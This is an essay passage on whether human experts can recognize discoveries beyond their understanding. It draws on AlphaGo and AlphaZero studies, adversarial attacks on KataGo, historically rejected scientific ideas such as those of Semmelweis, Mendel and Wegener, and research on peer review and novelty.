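But AlphaGo did contain something like a human judge. Its policy network ranked moves by how likely a human was to play them, and the search began with the moves it ranked highest. Maddison explained that the search could "overwhelm that bias" when it found that a move led to better outcomes. If DeepMind had made the program discard every move with less than a one in a thousand chance of being played by a human, it could never have played move 37, the most admired machine move of the match. The same filter would also have ruled out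 Lee's move 78, the most admired human move.

A living expert might have done better than that filter, because how likely people are to *play* a move is a poor guide to whether they would *approve* it. The breeders on Picbreeder, similarly, recognized pictures they could never have drawn. Suppose Redmond had been required to approve each of AlphaGo's moves before Huang placed the stone. At move 37, he would probably have asked whether there had been an error. If he had been told there hadn't, he might have allowed the move out of curiosity or refused it on general principles. We can't tell which from what he said at the time. If he had refused, AlphaGo would have lost one good move in one game. It would presumably have played its second choice and might still have won.

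Training the program on such approvals would have been much worse. After learning from human games, AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. If experts' opinions of each move had replaced the results of the games, the program would have learned to avoid fifth-line shoulder hits and everything else that teachers disliked. Silver and Sutton expect a ceiling on performance in this situation, because the expert judges the action before seeing what it leads to. An expert who picked the most interesting games after they were over would not have had this problem. Redmond admired the game with move 37 within hours, and a program that built on his choice would have kept the shoulder hit.

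A judge who sees only the move may also misread it because the machine is optimizing for something slightly different. As one of AlphaGo's developers explained during the broadcast, the program maximized its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was ahead, it would give up points to make its lead safer, and these moves looked slack to people used to judging a position by its score.

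### Whether Go players learned

The match changed how professionals saw their own game. Song Taegon, a Korean professional, said after the fourth game that people were reconsidering moves they had regarded as bad. Lee said AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a stronger version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his conclusion that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go".

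*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 to test whether players had improved. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game, where learning from AI seemed to be concentrated. For each position, KataGo chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the human's move scores 97.

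The average quality of Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. The comparison controlled for differences between individual players, so stronger players entering the record do not fully explain the rise.

Shin and colleagues also measured originality by finding the point in each game where the sequence of moves first departed from every earlier game in the database. An earlier departure counts as more novel. These departures should come later as the database grows, and at first they did, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

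Novel moves also got better. Before superhuman programs, the first novel move of a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. By KataGo's standards, therefore, professionals before 2016 were usually right to distrust unfamiliar moves. The same instinct made move 37 look wrong, but that move was an exception.

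Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved simply by memorizing what the programs did. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement when those were removed. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21 and nobody could have memorized the right answers. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. To test originality, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before the change, so that moves copied from the programs would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty remained.

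These tests make pure copying unlikely, but KataGo supplied the standard, so a player who absorbed its general style would score better even without copying any particular move. A higher score is evidence of real improvement only where KataGo is right. The study also compares play before and after AI, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence that AI was the cause. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves rose by over half a percentage point within a year of the release of the first free program of this kind. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years,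 and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

Players would level off like this if they had reached the end of what they could learn, in the sense of the formal definition of learnability. They may also have learned the easiest lessons first, or their methods of study may have stopped improving. A great deal certainly remained to be learned. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. On the standard Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

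It is also unclear how much of the change came from understanding. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) point to a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of such a program, and suggest that people may be copying its solutions and passing them on. A player can both copy and understand, for example by memorizing an opening and working out the reasons later. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that students can now learn far more by studying games played by AI.

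Shin and colleagues mention one possible case in which Go players made a discovery without machines and then lost it. Human play in the first ten moves seems to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then declined. They speculate that professionals may have found better openings but gave them up for worse ones because they could not fully appreciate their value. The dip is small and they did not investigate it further. If they are right, the whole profession wrongly rejected better openings, even though every game was a test of them. A small advantage in the opening is easily lost over the hundred or more moves that follow, so players may not be able to tell from wins and losses alone which openings were better.

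### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut and colleagues tried to extract specific ideas from a machine and teach them directly. They used the chess version of AlphaZero, which had learned the game without human examples. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can learn and use.

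When AlphaZero considers a position, its search finds a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. At each step of a line, the neural network has a certain pattern of internal activity, which one can write as a list of numbers. Let z⁺ be the pattern at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ the pattern at the corresponding step of an inferior one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v, using as few of the numbers as possible, such that

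v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

The direction v then represents something that increases along the lines AlphaZero chooses. If AlphaZero avoids something, the inequality reverses. Other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of the concept.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of single positions, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They kept the concept only if studying some examples helped the earlier version with new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared each remaining concept with patterns from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts,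 leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* then tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to find the patterns in the examples. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

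| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One puzzle shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That apparently wasted move prepared a later sacrifice of the queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a bishop and a knight worth 6 together. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not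 advanced.

The grandmasters described such ideas as "clever" and "very nice", but also as "not natural" and hard to spot. So they could appreciate ideas that they had missed and might not have found alone. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain in words what the examples of a single concept have in common. Apparently, a grandmaster could learn to use an idea that no one could state. Premise (2) has to allow for this kind of partial understanding.

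Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proof of concept. The study had four participants and no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned a more general lesson, to look for moves that go against their instincts, though players at this level routinely do that already. The selection of concepts and players matters even more for the limit argument. The researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn from a few examples, and taught them to some of the best players in the world. The results show that people can learn some knowledge unique to a machine, but not how much of it.

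### When the strange move is a mistake

Despite these successes, AlphaGo's own games give people reason not to defer to a strong machine whenever its choices look odd. In the film, the team prepares for the match knowing that the program suffers from what they call delusions, and expects some weaknesses to remain. In the fifth game, Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one that had lost AlphaGo the fourth. Google's report of the game left open whether an early move that looked like a mistake might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won the game, but the win did not settle the question.

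Later work revealed more serious failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but was so weak at ordinary Go that human amateurs could beat it. In its best-known strategy, the program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once.

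People could understand this strategy by studying the games. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned it and consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. The strategy also worked against other Go programs, and versions of KataGo trained to resist it remained vulnerable.

In these positions, the amateur is a better judge than the machine. Any competent player can see that the ring is about to be captured, and an arbiter with a veto would have been right to overrule KataGo's moves elsewhere on the board. A record of wins would not have revealed this weakness, because it reflects only the opponents the program has faced, and nobody had played this way before. KataGo also supplied the second opinion on move 37 and the scores in the study by Shin and colleagues. Its judgement is probably sound on the ordinary professional positions in that study, which are close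 to the ones it trained on, but its strength alone doesn't guarantee that it is right about a position that looks strange to everyone else.

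## Correct scientific ideas that experts rejected or overlooked

Go players made up their minds about move 37 within a day, because AlphaGo won the game. Scientists often have no such result by which to judge a strange idea, and some correct ideas have gone without general acceptance for decades. These cases seem to support the limit argument, since competent people met something valuable and rejected or overlooked it. Their reasons differed from case to case, though popular accounts tend to blame closed-minded experts every time.

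### Semmelweis

According to the popular story, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis proved in the 1840s that doctors could save new mothers by washing their hands, and his colleagues refused to do it. He worked at a Vienna hospital with two maternity clinics. The First Clinic was staffed by doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, and the Second by midwives. The hospital sent women to the two clinics mostly on alternate days, yet far more women died of childbed fever in the First. In 1847 a student cut the finger of a pathologist, Jakob Kolletschka, during an autopsy. Kolletschka died, and his body showed the same damage as the mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matters" on their hands. From June he made them wash their hands in chlorine before they entered the First Clinic.

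The story of Semmelweis leaves out how weak the first published evidence for handwashing was. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) re-examined the figures in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. A supporter published results for only the last seven months of 1847, when 3.04% of mothers in the First Clinic died, still three times the rate in the Second. The rate for the five months before handwashing began was supposedly 5.6%. Lynøe and colleagues think this figure is a mistake, because Semmelweis's table gives 912 births for February, when about 300 was normal. They put the true rate at 7.8%, in which case the error would have hidden nearly half the improvement.

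The washing rule was also incomplete, because doctors washed on entering the clinic but not between patients. After examining a woman with an infected tumour, they passed the infection to the women they examined next. Once Semmelweis made them wash between patients too, mortality fell to 1.27% in 1848, slightly below the midwives' 1.33%. He did not publish this much improved result until 1861. In the meantime, according to *Ignaz Semmelweis: a victim of harassment?*, his friends spread the theory by word of mouth without mentioning that living patients could also be a source of infection.

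His critics therefore had some reasonable objections. Professor Levy in Copenhagen doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill anyone, and thought the fall in deaths might be a statistical fluctuation. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* quotes Charles Meigs, an influential obstetrician, who asked why a contagion would attack women who had just given birth and spare everybody else. Nobody could give him a good answer. Most doctors in continental Europe blamed such diseases on bad air and regarded microorganisms as a product of disease, not its cause.

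Many doctors who rejected Semmelweis's explanation for chlorine washing nevertheless adopted the practice. They could judge that a procedure was worth keeping without accepting any account of why it worked. Lynøe and colleagues suspect that he would have persuaded more people if he had presented the washing as a black box, without his theory. They also point to a motive for resistance unrelated to understanding, since accepting his results meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of their own patients. Joseph Lister's antiseptic spray met much less resistance about twenty years later. It cleaned the air above a wound, which fit the prevailing theory and did not imply that doctors were to blame.

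### Mendel

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, crossed pea plants for years and found that traits such as seed colour reappeared among their descendants in regular ratios. He explained the ratios by separate hereditary units that each parent passes on. His paper came out in 1866, but biologists did not recognize its importance until 1900. *Johann Gregor Mendel: paragon of experimental science* reports that several publications mentioned the paper during those 34 years, contrary to the popular story that nobody had read it. The authors who mentioned it missed its main point.

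Mendel knew that his results were "not easily compatible with our contemporary scientific knowledge", as he wrote in a letter quoted in *Johann Gregor Mendel: Born to be a scientist?*. He presented them to the local naturalists' society partly in the hope that somebody would repeat the experiments. Opinion was divided, and as far as he knew nobody tried. The botanist Carl von Nägeli is the only scientist of the 1860s known to have corresponded with him about the work, and Vyskot and Siroky (2022), in *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, call the exchange unproductive. Mendel went on to study hawkweed, Nägeli's speciality. It was an unlucky choice, because hawkweed usually sets seed without fertilization and so doesn't show the ratios that peas do.

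*A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* lists several competing explanations for the neglect of Mendel's paper. Few copies circulated, Mendel largely gave up research after becoming abbot of his monastery, and botanists failed to see the significance of his results. The botanists' failure may be smaller than it sounds, because Mendel describes the results in his letter as an explanation of how hybrids develop, and a botanist of the time could fairly have filed the paper with other careful work on plant hybrids. The historian Robert Olby argued in 1979 that Mendel himself saw it much the same way. Biologists came to read the paper as a theory of heredity once they had seen chromosomes divide and were looking for something that behaved like Mendel's units. This is close to what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap, in which the problems that would show a concept's worth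 do not exist yet.

### Wegener

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rock formations that continue on the other side of the Atlantic, and fossils of the same land animals and plants on continents separated by an ocean. But he could not identify a force strong enough to move a continent. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, which the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements suggesting that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true rate is about two centimetres.

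In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the lack of a mechanism, the reason textbooks often give, cannot fully explain why geologists rejected drift. Geologists had accepted other phenomena, such as ice ages, before anyone knew what caused them. And by the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a mechanism close to the modern view, in which slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents along. Oreskes attributes the especially firm rejection in the United States partly to beliefs about scientific method. American geologists thought that one should gather facts and weigh several hypotheses against them, and Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and looked for support.

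Some geologists, notably in South Africa, accepted drift all along. Most of the others changed their minds in the 1960s, when magnetic surveys showed new crust forming along mid-ocean ridges and spreading outward. Before then, they had understood Wegener's claim but thought it was wrong, so this is the clearest false rejection of the four cases and the least useful to the limit argument.

### Ramanujan

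In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 formulas with hardly any proofs. Two other Cambridge mathematicians, usually identified as H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, had reportedly received similar letters and offered no help. M. J. M. Hill in London had looked at some of Ramanujan's work and decided he had ability but did not know how to handle infinite series. One result Hill called erroneous was 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12. It is false under the ordinary definition of an infinite sum but true under other definitions, which Ramanujan had not explained.

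Hardy recognized some of Ramanujan's formulas as known results and proved others, with more effort than he had expected. He could not prove a few formulas on continued fractions at all, but he decided they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He was right about those, although some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were wrong. Others had recognized Ramanujan's ability before Hardy did. Mathematicians in India had been publishing his work since 1911, and his supporters there had found him money and a job.

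Hardy's judgement poses a difficulty for premise (2) of the limit argument, which says that people can judge interesting only what they at least partly understand. He knew what the formulas stated but had no idea why they were true. He relied on the ones he could check, on the quality of the rest, and on a guess about what kind of person could have written them. If that counts as partial understanding, the premise requires very little understanding. However, Hardy was among the world's best judges of this kind of mathematics, and his very able colleagues had not seen what he saw, so a search that depended on any one of these mathematicians would have needed luck to choose the right one.

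### Resistance and prematurity

In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had examined religious and ideological opposition to science much more closely than opposition from scientists themselves. He traced scientists' opposition to several sources, including existing theories, beliefs about proper method, the discoverer's low standing and the boundaries between specialities. All of these appear in the four cases. For example, Ramanujan had no standing in Cambridge, and Wegener was a meteorologist proposing a theory about geology.

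Barber mostly explains why people resist ideas they could have assessed. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent described a different obstacle. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. He wanted a criterion that did more than restate that an idea had been ignored, because otherwise calling it "ahead of its time" would not explain why it was ignored.

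Stent's main example is the discovery that genes consist of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that an extract from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could permanently change another strain, and that the active substance was DNA. Geneticists knew about the result and discussed it. Yet at a symposium in 1950 to mark 50 years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave it more than a passing reference, and he doubted that the DNA was pure. According to Stent, geneticists could not build on the finding because chemists believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular order, and such a molecule would have been unable to carry hereditary information.

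By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the four units of DNA occur in different proportions in different species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters the cell and most of its protein stays outside. Geneticists could now see how DNA might work, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code.

Stent's criterion resembles learnability in the formal definition of open-endedness, meaning whether what an observer already knows helps with what comes next. On his account, observers who were stuck in 1944 were no longer stuck in 1952 because they had learned the intermediate steps, even though their brains were no better. A premature discovery is thus out of reach at a particular time, while premise (3) requires discoveries that stay out of reach.

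Other accounts of Avery's discovery differ from Stent's. Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, mentions a long debate with Stent over it in *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), a letter about his own experience. Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, otherwise defends Stent but separates the responses by field. Microbiologists accepted the discovery and soon repeated the experiment in other bacteria. Protein chemists rejected it, objecting that a trace of protein in the extract might have been responsible. Most geneticists worked on higher organisms and lacked the biochemistry to assess that objection, so they neither accepted nor rejected the claim.

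### The case for ignoring premature claims

Stent did not think scientists should have been more open-minded. He applied his criterion to claims that were still unresolved when he wrote. In the 1960s, experimental psychologists had reported transferring a memory by training one animal and injecting an extract of its tissue into another. This would have been enormously important if true, but few neurophysiologists tried to check it. Stent thought they were right not to, because nothing known about the brain suggested how a molecule could store and deliver a learned task, and so even a positive result would have left them with nothing to build on.

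During the First World War, the physical chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He had strong experimental support, but the theory conflicted with what physicists had just learned about electrical forces, and leading authorities found it ridiculous. In the 1930s, work on the forces between molecules showed that gases could behave as he had said. Polanyi still thought his critics had acted properly. In his view, scientists must presume that evidence against the accepted picture is mistaken, even when they can't explain it, because most such evidence is. Hook quotes his warning that "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would otherwise swamp the journals.

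Stent's historical examples, from the work of Mendel, Avery and Polanyi, were all correct. His examples from his own time were memory transfer and extrasensory perception, and neither has won general acceptance in the half-century since. He applied the same criterion to both groups, but he could choose the historical examples from ideas that had since been accepted.

Hook gives more examples of claims that turned out to be wrong. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA that contained elementary chemical errors. He also promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which failed in trials. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but almost none of the many laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment succeeded. Hook also lists a few claims that were later vindicated, such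 as Ida Noddack's suggestion in 1934 that Enrico Fermi had unknowingly split the atom, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. He thinks initial doubt was defensible even in these cases.

Lederberg likewise called resistance "indispensable", but he wanted at least one journal to accept an unusual result. He also thought researchers should be able to apply to many funders, with some way to discount a single sceptic's veto.

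### Whether journals and funders turn down the best work

Individual stories cannot show how often good work meets resistance. Juan Campanario collected accounts by Nobel laureates and found 19 whose discoveries the scientific community had resisted and 24 whose papers on prize-winning work had run into trouble with editors or referees. Such resistance is therefore not extremely rare among Nobel laureates. But the laureates chose what to recall, and the collection has no comparison group of researchers whose papers were rightly rejected.

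Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals about ten years earlier. The journals published 62 of them. Another 757 eventually came out elsewhere, and 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition. Manuscripts that reviewers liked better generally received more citations, but the journals had rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most.

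The journals accepted so few papers that they would often have missed the top 14 by chance. A random draw of 62 from the 819 papers that were eventually published would miss all 14 about a third of the time. Editors rejected 12 of the 15 most-cited papers (80%) without sending them to a reviewer, but they did the same to 77% of all submissions. These figures suggest that the editors could not tell outstanding work from the rest, not that they were especially hostile to it. That is still a serious failing, especially because publication in a famous journal tends to attract citations, which would have favored the papers they accepted. Citations are only a rough measure of value, though, and a clinical journal may reject an excellent laboratory study because it is off topic.

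In other studies, editors and reviewers did better. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* examined the earlier rejections of papers that journals eventually published. Papers that became the most-cited tenth in their journal were only 23% as likely as the others to have been rejected earlier without review, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study of economics journals in which Card and DellaVigna found that reviewers' recommendations predicted later citations even among papers the journals rejected. Judges apparently recognize good work fairly well but are much less reliable about the few papers that matter most. Recognizing those few may be more important in an open-ended search, because so much descends from a few artifacts.

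Much of the sorting also happens very quickly, before peer review. The University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends in top science journals* describes an analysis of more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2020. Editors at *Science* rejected about 80% of the journal's submissions without review. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that when several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions, they agreed only modestly and differed mainly over subjective criteria such as novelty and likely interest.

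### Whether novelty itself counts against an idea

The limit argument is specifically about strange work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied such work by redesigning a grant competition at an American medical school. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers and randomly gave each one 15 of 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature.

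Proposals' scores first rose with novelty and then fell, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and features such as length, the estimated loss from the least to the most novel proposal was 2.67 points on a ten-point scale. This is a large effect, but without the adjustments it shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also had no independent measure of quality, and they concede that highly novel proposals might really have been worse on average.

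One of them, Christoph Riedl, said in *Highly novel research proposals being systematically rejected* (Times Higher Education, 2016) that "humans just have cognitive limits in what they are able to understand". That is close to premise (2), but in the same experiment, the reviewers who knew most about a proposal's subject gave it the lowest scores, about one point below those who knew least. If not understanding an idea were enough to make people reject it, outsiders should have been the harshest. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more of what could go wrong. Expertise did not significantly reduce the penalty for novelty either, so choosing reviewers who knew the subject better would not obviously have helped the most novel proposals.

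Newer tests have found less hostility to novelty. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2021) reported that reviewers at the top journal in its data neither favoured nor penalized novelty, while the journal's editors strongly favoured it, even among papers of similar quality. The published version of the study covered 49 journals. According to Wadley's summary, *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty*, reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts, and journals rewarded novel work that was well situated in the existing literature. That qualification matters because Stent would not call such work premature. Journals do seem to take longer to accept novel papers. Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) presents evidence of this delay from 700,000 publications.

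### Late recognition

A judge may also accept an idea only after a delay. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked for such delays in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), which studied the research articles published in 2001 across all sciences. They called a paper novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper, going back to 1980, had cited together. A new pair counted for more when the two journals had little in common. One example, a paper on how a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder works, cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. The discovery later prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

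Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of ending up among the most-cited 1% in their field, and their citation counts were 15% more spread out, according to the researchers' article in Social Science Space. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching that top group, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so novelty alone is a poor reason to expect a paper to get there.

VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science* reports that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be hits in the first three years after publication, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Highly novel papers owed their success to readers in other fields and had no significant advantage in their own. A panel of specialists that met two years after publication would therefore have undervalued them. The main measure of novelty is biased,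 however, because it counted a new pair of journals only if a later paper used it again within three years, which excluded combinations that nobody took up.

Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay for more than 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and added up how far the paper fell below that line in each year between. If c is the number of citations in year t and ℓ is the height of the line in that year, the score is

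B = Σ (ℓ − c) / max(1, c).

A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 10 over ten years follows a straight line and scores 0. One that receives no citations for ten years and then 10 at once falls further below that line each year until the citations arrive, and scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. Ke and colleagues found that scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between extreme cases and ordinary papers. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what is now called quantum entanglement was near the top. Researchers in another field were often the first to notice an overlooked paper. But a paper can score high only if citations eventually arrive, so the measure cannot identify valuable papers that are still overlooked.

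### The arithmetic of rejection

None of these studies shows that judges should accept more strange ideas, because that depends on how many strange ideas are wrong. Suppose scientists receive 10,000 strange claims, and 10 of them are right. A fairly good judge who accepts 90% of the right claims and only 5% of the wrong ones would accept 9 right claims and about 500 wrong ones. Fewer than 2% of the accepted claims would be right.

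Given 10 right claims and about 10,000 wrong ones, a stricter judge who accepts half of the right claims and one in a thousand of the wrong ones will accept 5 right claims and about 10 wrong ones. About a third of the claims this judge accepts are therefore right, although a historian could easily make the judge look foolish by listing the five great discoveries the judge rejected.

| Method of judging | Right claims passed | Wrong claims passed | Share of passed claims that are right |
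|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge (90% of right claims, 5% of wrong) | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Strict judge (50% of right claims, 0.1% of wrong) | 5 | about 10 | 33% |
| Three lenient judges in a row, with independent errors | about 7 | about 1 | 85% |

The lenient judge saves four more discoveries and sends about 494 more claims for testing. If every test requires the same resources, this is worthwhile when a discovery is worth more than about 120 tests. That is usually the case in mathematics or computing, where a test may take seconds, but few discoveries are worth 120 ten-year clinical trials.

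Accepting a false idea and rejecting a correct one can both lead to deaths. According to Hook, more than 300,000 people died avoidably because the South African government followed the biologist Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS. In Vienna, Semmelweis's successors opposed his theory and let handwashing lapse, and by 1854 mortality in the First Clinic had risen again to 9.1%.

The last row of the table shows why a series of checks does better than a single verdict if the judges make their mistakes independently. Three geologists with the same training would probably all have rejected continental drift. The cases suggest choosing judges with different backgrounds, since Hardy saw what others in Cambridge had not, and readers in other fields recognized novel papers that specialists had passed over. Even a good process will let through a lot of disappointing work. Under every review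 system that Esarey simulated in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, an average reader would find most accepted papers below the journal's standard.

A high rate of rejection proves little about the limit argument. A judge who rejects half of all great discoveries slows the search but does not stop it, because others can build on the half that are accepted. The limit argument holds only if the share accepted falls to zero as discoveries become more superhuman. Scores fell for the most novel proposals in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, which hints at such a decline. But those proposals came from medical researchers hoping to impress other medical researchers, so they provide little evidence about how experts would judge much stranger ideas.

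### Applying the cases to machines

We cannot learn from historical cases whether people would recognize the value of a discovery that humans could never understand. We know that Mendel's readers missed something only because later biologists understood it. If a discovery had been permanently beyond human understanding, nobody could have put it on a list of wrongly rejected ideas. Such a list would also omit a good idea that its author abandoned and nobody had again. Collections like Campanario's therefore miss an unknown number of good ideas that were lost. They also leave out the many rejected ideas that were rightly forgotten, which makes rejected ideas look better than they are.

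People came up with all the ideas in these cases. Wegener drew on maps and fossils that any geologist could inspect, and Ramanujan's formulas used symbols that Hardy had known since school. A machine's discovery might depend on concepts that no person has formed. These cases show that experts can reject ideas they are able to understand and sometimes accept ideas they cannot yet explain, but we cannot infer from them how experts would treat an idea they were unable to learn.

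Machines can also lower the share of accepted claims that are right. Suppose a system adds 90,000 strange claims, all wrong, to the original 10,000. The lenient judge still passes 9 right claims but now passes about 5,000 wrong ones, so the share of passed claims that are right drops below 0.2%. Journals were already under this kind of pressure before the surge of machine results in 2026. *Science* and *Science Advances* together received more than 50,000 submissions in 2025, and the University of Vermont's report links the growing number of scientific papers to AI. If reviewers respond by becoming stricter or spending less time on each claim, they will miss more of the good ones, even if they understand them as well as before.

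On the other hand, a machine can repeat an experiment, which Mendel could not persuade anyone to do. Where a computer can run the test, a system could present a strange claim with a thousand repetitions and every variation a sceptic might ask for. Semmelweis would have had a much easier time if his first published figures had been the ones from 1848. Repetition helps most when people doubt that a result is real. It doesn't speed up a trial that has to wait for patients to recover or die, and it helps less when a discovery is premature. On Stent's account, another hundred repetitions of Avery's experiment would not have shown geneticists how DNA could carry information. They needed Chargaff's measurements, which came from a different line of work and supplied a missing step. For people to accept a machine's premature discovery, the machine would also have to find intermediate results that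 they could follow.

The harm from rejecting or overlooking a correct discovery also depends on whether a record of it survives. Mendel's paper stayed in libraries for 34 years, so the botanists who obtained the same results in 1900 could find it. Wegener's evidence was still in print when the magnetic surveys arrived. An open-ended system that deletes whatever its judges reject would have lost both, and a mistake that delayed biology by a generation would have been permanent unless the system made the same discovery again.

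## Proofs that computers can check and people cannot read

In November 2026, computers checked every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with an AI system. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't understand why, and nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Biologists, by contrast, already understood why Mendel was right by the time they could tell that he was.

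### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, including the steps that a journal proof leaves for experts to fill in. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but they generally use a computer because it has so many steps.

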